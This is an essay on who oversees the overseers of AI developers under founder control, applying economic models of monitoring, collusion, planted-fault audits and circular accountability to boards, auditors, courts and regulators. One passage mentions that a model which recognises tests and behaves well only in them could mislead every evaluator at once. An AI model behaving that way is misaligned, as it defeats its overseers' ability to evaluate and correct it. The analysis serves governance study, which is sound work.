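People usually quote this question in Latin as *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, or "who will guard the guards themselves?" It comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who was writing about husbands who have their wives guarded because they distrust them. Juvenal didn't trust the guards either. Plato was more optimistic about five centuries earlier. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that the guardians of a city must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz's (2007) Nobel lecture in economics, presents both views.

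In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz considered people who load a truck together. The loaded truck doesn't show how hard each person worked, so each has a reason to slack, and the team needs someone to watch. To keep the monitor from slacking too, Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the monitor keep whatever money is left after everyone else is paid, so that slacking would reduce the monitor's own income.

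In 1986, Jean Tirole added collusion to a model of supervision. An owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker, who can pay the supervisor to hide evidence. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much to reveal the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it.

Hurwicz was interested in why rules that look well designed still fail. Economists often study Nash equilibria, in which nobody gains by changing only their own move. Hurwicz argued that such an equilibrium may still need enforcement, because the analysis covers only the moves that the rules allow, and real people can also cheat. For enforcement to succeed, somebody has to make cheating less attractive than obeying.

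A founder with most of the votes is harder to check than the rule-breakers Hurwicz describes. The founder can dismiss an inconvenient board without breaking any rule, so better enforcement of the existing rules wouldn't help.

### How much does another layer add?

An overseer who can fail may still succeed most of the time, and several fallible overseers together may be good enough, so the regress argument (that every overseer needs another overseer) is weaker than it seems.

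As an illustrative example, suppose that a company's directors, its internal safety team and an external auditor each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous problem. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the founder silences all three at once, by replacing the directors, dismissing the head of safety and ending the auditor's contract. The chance that nobody raises the alarm becomes

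0.20 + (0.80 × 0.027) ≈ 22%.

The risk is about eight times higher, even though the three overseers are as competent as before. Adding a fourth whom the founder could silence along with the others would reduce it only to about 20.6%, and no number of such overseers could bring it below 20%. A fourth whom the founder couldn't reach would reduce it to about 6.6%. Even a mediocre outsider who missed half of all problems would reduce it to 11%, so being out of the founder's reach matters much more here than skill.

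Overseers can fail together for reasons other than the founder. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them may mislead the internal team and every outside evaluator at once. Overseers also tend to come from the same small group of specialists, read the same papers and share the same blind spots. The calculation treats the fourth overseer's mistakes as independent, which is probably too optimistic.

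### What silence is worth to an auditor

Another illustrative example shows why an auditor might say nothing. Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault, and reporting it would cost the auditor a $10 million contract. If the auditor stays silent, there is a 5% chance that the truth comes out, in which case lawsuits and lost business would cost $50 million. The expected cost of silence is

0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million.

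An auditor who cared only about money would therefore keep quiet and expect to be $7.5 million better off. Keeping quiet would no longer be profitable if the chance of exposure rose above 20%, if the cost of exposure rose above $200 million, or if less than $2.5 million of income depended on the client's goodwill.

The last of these is probably the easiest to change. A fixed term that the company can't cut short would remove much of the $10 million from the calculation. Most specialist evaluators, by contrast, couldn't pay a $200 million penalty, and a fine beyond what they own wouldn't deter them any further.

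Many auditors would report the fault anyway, because they are honest or went into the work out of concern about AI. Hurwicz called people like this "intervenors" and thought they existed but were perhaps rare. They need power, money or public respect as well as good intentions. They also have to be hired, and a company that picks its own auditor can avoid anyone with a reputation for being difficult.

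An auditor can also avoid finding anything it would have to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended Tirole's model to cover a worker who pays the supervisor to stop looking, as well as one who pays for a false report. In an AI audit, the two sides could do this without a bribe by agreeing on a narrow scope. Customers may then mistake a clean report on a few controls for approval of the whole system, as Desai warned. Bac and Kucuksenel found that the owner can ignore deals of this kind if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. This favours automatic checks, such as comparing the two logs that would have revealed Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters.

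The kind of evidence matters too. Economists call information "hard" if a supervisor can conceal it but can't forge it. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that when a supervisor monitors a worker's effort and the information is hard, the possibility of collusion costs the owner nothing extra. A record of which conversations went through a filter is fairly hard information, but a judgment that a model's overall risk is "very low" is soft, and an auditor can slant it without leaving a trace.

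All of these models assume an honest owner at the top who wants to know the truth and pays for it. At a founder-controlled AI developer, the founder has the owner's power but may also have something to hide. No reward scheme works if the founder both sets the rewards and benefits from the overseers' silence.

### Make the overseer bear the loss

Alchian and Demsetz would make whoever receives the profits the final overseer. At Meta or SpaceX that is largely the founder, who owns a great deal of stock and loses heavily if the company fails. Their answer suits the problem they had in mind, lazy work, but it assumes that the person at the top bears the losses from poor oversight. That isn't true of a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

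Ownership can discourage an overseer from checking. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, disputed the idea that the monitor should be the owner. In his model, an owner would rather not check a worker's effort, because the owner has to pay the worker if the effort is proven. A founder who oversees safety is in a similar position, since a bad finding could delay a release the founder wants.

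A company could make other overseers bear some of the loss, for example by holding back part of its directors' pay for ten years and canceling it if a serious problem was discovered. But a director who already owns a fortune in stock would hardly notice, and a poorer one might become afraid to approve anything.

### Test the overseer

Rahman's own solution starts with the example of a restaurant whose owner, Ann, asks Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. Bob can skip the counting if she pays him a flat wage, and he can invent mismatches if she pays him for reporting them. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money out of the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

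Governments and companies already test their staff with staged cases. Airport security officials add images of bombs to the screens that baggage inspectors watch, and shops hire people to pose as customers. In AI, an examiner can plant a fault in a model, as Anthropic's researchers did when they gave a model a hidden objective for four teams to find.

Rahman's formula makes the payments very uneven when planted faults are rare. Suppose an audit costs the auditor $1 million in work and one model in 20 contains a planted fault. The auditor would get about $1.05 million for correctly passing a clean model and $20 million for finding a fault. Always guessing "clean" would earn $1 million on average, and so would always guessing "faulty". Doing the work would earn $2 million on average, or $1 million after the cost of the audit, so the auditor would do equally well by working or guessing. Slightly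 larger payments would make honest work the better choice.

The scheme has a worse problem when applied to AI, because nobody knows whether the 19 models without planted faults are safe. Ann, at least in the simple version of the story, can assume that nothing was wrong on the nights she left the till alone. If the examiner paid auditors only for passing those 19 models, an auditor who found a real fault in one would lose money. Planted faults can therefore show whether auditors are looking, but somebody else has to judge what they find in the other models.

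The tests also have to stay secret, and Rahman acknowledged that his contract could fail if the people involved colluded. For example, the accounting firm KPMG hired people from the American body that inspects financial auditors. Some of KPMG's senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the inspectors planned to examine, and used them to revise their work before the inspectors arrived. KPMG agreed in 2019 to pay a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating in its training exams.

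Hurwicz pointed out that some rules need no guards, such as spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Similarly, a developer could store a model so that releasing it required a digital key held by an outsider. This would remove some of the pressure on individuals, but someone would still have to install the lock and make sure there were no unlocked copies. The lock could also fail, as OpenAI's kill switch did in September 2026.

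### Guardians in a circle

If a chain of overseers can't go on forever, it could form a circle. Hurwicz imagined three guards. The first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Every guard is watched, but the arrangement works only if being watched keeps them honest. That is a large assumption, because the three could agree to share the treasure.

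Bendor and Swistak (2024), in *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, proved that everyone in an organisation can be held accountable only if accountability runs in a circle. If everyone has a reviewer, the chain from one person to their reviewer, then to that reviewer's reviewer, never ends. Since the organisation has a limited number of members, the chain must eventually return to someone already on it. Kings avoided this conclusion by claiming to answer to God, which put a perfect reviewer at the top.

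A circle of review can still include too few people. Bendor and Swistak give the example of Caesar, Pompey and Crassus, who could all review one another while nobody else reviewed them. They call such a group an oligarchy, and prove that an organisation avoids both oligarchy and one-man rule only if a circle of review connects every pair of its members.

Founder control fits this description well, because the directors supervise the chief executive, whose votes elect them. Everyone has a reviewer on paper, but outsiders can't intervene. A board that chooses its own successors, such as the OpenAI Foundation's, is also largely closed to outsiders, although the conditions agreed with two attorneys general give them some ability to intervene. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could become a larger version of the same arrangement, with developers judging each other.

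If outsiders oversee the overseers, amateurs will judge experts. Bendor and Swistak estimate that mastering a demanding field takes about ten years, so a person could master at most five in a 50-year career. Founders can therefore object, often correctly, that a judge or an attorney general doesn't understand their models. Generals make the same objection to civilian ministers, but democracies keep the ministers in charge. Amateurs can also judge many of the questions that matter, such as whether the company ran a test it had promised to run or whether the chief executive ignored a written warning.

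The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite has long argued that guardians should check one another in a circle, because a hierarchy of guardians fails when the one at the top is corrupt. Institutions, like fish, "rot from the head down", he wrote. In *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice* (2006), he proposes that prosecutors, courts, the press and human rights groups all check one another. He accepts that members of a circle can fall into groupthink, so each circle also needs a check from outside.

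Some of his evidence comes from restorative justice, in which offenders, victims and their families meet to agree on how to repair a harm. Declan Roche examined 25 such programmes in six countries. He found that most of the accountability came from the participants themselves, who were better at preventing outcomes that were too harsh than ones that were too lenient. Courts and prosecutors more often stepped in when an outcome was too lenient. These meetings are very different from decisions about AI models, but if the pattern carries over, directors and evaluators who know one another well will probably be better at correcting unfair criticism of a developer than at noticing that they have all become too relaxed.

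Braithwaite also describes what Australian regulators did when the employees responsible for an offence refused to accept responsibility. They invited the employees' boss to the next meeting, and if the boss was even more stubborn, they brought in someone more senior. At a founder-controlled company, the regulator would soon have nobody more senior to invite. It would have to turn to people outside the company, perhaps large customers or the firms that supply its computing power.

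### People who gain by exposing a failure

Oversight can work without especially honest overseers if some of them benefit from catching the others. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own superiors. Senior judicial officials stopped the scheme with a sting operation. They were unelected and may not have cared much about honesty, but the arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame.

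This solution assumes that the ambitious person can see the wrongdoing and gains more from exposing it than from joining in. An American attorney general who hopes to become governor has a good reason to take on a famous technology company. Rival developers have a reason too, but they can't see one another's unreleased models. They may also want to avoid a scandal that would bring stricter laws for all of them.

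A motivated rival can bring useful evidence to light, as Musk did when the trial in his lawsuit against OpenAI produced evidence that the company's safety committee had delayed models. But the trial came more than two years after the board's failure in 2023, and Musk lost. His complaints were also easier to dismiss because he was known to run a competitor. Ambition can also distort the choice of target, since a prosecutor looking for headlines may prefer a shocking chatbot conversation to a dull but more dangerous fault in a test.

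### Readers, judges and voters

Publication lets any reader help oversee the overseers. The argument for it rests on reputation. In *Guarding the guardians*, Lie-Panis (2026) argues that good institutions extend people's ordinary concern for reputation to millions of strangers, with one layer of accountability supporting the next. He also argues that institutions can only amplify cooperation that already makes sense for people, and that whether it makes sense depends on material security and social ties.

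If developers choose their auditors, a reputation for discretion may win an AI auditor more work than one for bluntness. Publishing audit findings helps when they reach people who would be harmed by a dangerous release and can do something about it. But readers can't react to findings that a company has removed, and by themselves they have no power to stop a model's release.

Courts do have that power, but a judge can't act until someone with the right to sue brings a case. An appeal to a higher court only adds another overseer. In a democracy, the chain of oversight eventually leads to the politicians who appoint judges and write laws, and from them to the voters.

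Hurwicz thought voters could end the regress. If the police are corrupt and their elected supervisors tolerate it, voters can vote the supervisors out, which gives the next ones a reason to behave. The voters are also subject to the police, so this is another, very large circle of oversight. His solution assumes that elections are free and that voters learn what happened and care enough to change their vote.

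American voters seem to care about AI. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cited a poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and another in which 57% wanted immediate federal regulation. But a voter has one vote to cover AI, taxes, wars, health care and everything else, so a politician can ignore a popular view on AI and still win. Elections are also infrequent. Members of the House of Representatives face voters every two years, and a developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release six or seven in that time. Voters can change the rules for later models, but they can't stop a release that is only days away.

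### Where each chain ends

The designs in earlier sections differ mainly in who has the last word:

| Overseer | Last appointer | Last payer | Who can remove it | Who can enforce its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder-elected board | The founder | The company | The founder | The board, until the founder replaces it |
| Company safety board | Management or the board of directors | The company | Usually whoever set it up | Nobody, unless a contract or the charter gives it power |
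| Minority-elected directors | Shareholders other than the founder | The company | Those shareholders, if the charter says so | The full board, where the founder's directors can outvote them |
| Outside trust | The trustees, who choose their successors | Usually the company | Fellow trustees, or whoever can change the trust | The directors it appoints, if they hold a majority and agree |
| Hired auditor | Management or the board of directors | The company | Management or the board of directors | Nobody, unless the report reaches someone with power |
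| Publicly supervised auditor | The company or a public body, under rules that officials set | The company, directly or through a levy | The supervisor, and sometimes the company | A regulator or court, if the law gives it power over the company |

The company pays in every row, which is hard to avoid because it has the money and creates the risk. The rows differ in whether it can stop paying. A levy required by law is much safer for the overseer than a contract that comes up for renewal.

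In the first two rows and the fifth, the chain of oversight usually leads back to the founder within a step or two. A minority-elected director is harder to dismiss, but answers to investors who may also want the release. An outside trust is the most independent of founders and investors, but it is still a private arrangement and can end in a small, closed group. Anthropic's trustees, for example, choose one another, and the founders and employees together can override them.

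Only the overseers in the last row answer to the general public, through officials and the politicians who appoint them, and only if the public body has real authority. A licensing office that keeps a list of approved auditors but never inspects their work would have the same formal line of accountability without that authority.

### What if the state abuses its power?

Making the government the final overseer makes sense only if it is a better guardian than the founder. It might not be, because developers may capture their regulator, so that it protects them from criticism, or officials may use their power over developers for their own purposes.

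A familiar worry is that companies will capture their regulator. Braithwaite argues that money will corrupt any regulation that involves only the state and business, so it must include a third party. For AI, this could be a group of independent scientists or a public-interest organisation with the right to see audit reports and to challenge a regulator that does nothing. Third parties can have conflicts of interest too, especially if they depend on donations from people who own shares in developers.

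The US government's recent behaviour gives reason to worry about misuse. Austin recounts that President Trump threatened frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. The Federal Trade Commission had meanwhile opened an investigation into possible harm to consumers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of the Accord, revealed the investigation the next morning, and joined Trump's AI task force a few days later. Austin thinks the government can tolerate the cooperation it likes and threaten antitrust action against the rest. Whether or not that is the plan, a company that wanted to delay a model for safety reasons would have to consider how the president might react.

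People who fear one founder controlling a powerful AI have at least as much reason to fear one politician controlling it, because a government has police, prosecutors and an army and can do more harm than a founder. An official who can block any model could use that power to punish a company that criticised the president, or to demand special access to the model in return for approval.

Making regulators independent of politicians only partly solves this, because it also makes them less answerable to voters. The US Supreme Court faced that problem in a 2010 case about the body that inspects financial auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the body's members only for good cause, and the president was usually understood to face the same limit in removing the commissioners. The Court struck down the members' protection by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that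 with two layers of protection, voters couldn't hold the president responsible for what the body did.

When overseers check each other in a circle, no one level of government has to be trusted completely. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, contrasted this arrangement with a hierarchy whose ultimate guardians are part of the state. He noted that developing countries mostly have fewer campaign groups and weaker regulators, so a circle is harder to build there. The United States has plenty of possible members. State attorneys general don't work for the president, as OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware illustrate, and federal judges keep their jobs when the government changes. European regulators answer to different voters.

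The kind of power matters as well as who holds it. An order to wait 30 days, which lapses unless a judge extends it, gives a dishonest official much less to sell than an open-ended licence does. The official should also have to publish reasons and have no say over what the model tells its users. These limits protect a developer from a government that wants to stop it unfairly, but they do nothing about a government that wants a dangerous model released, perhaps because it fears losing a race with China. In that case, a founder who refused might be the only check left, and the security of founder control would be useful.
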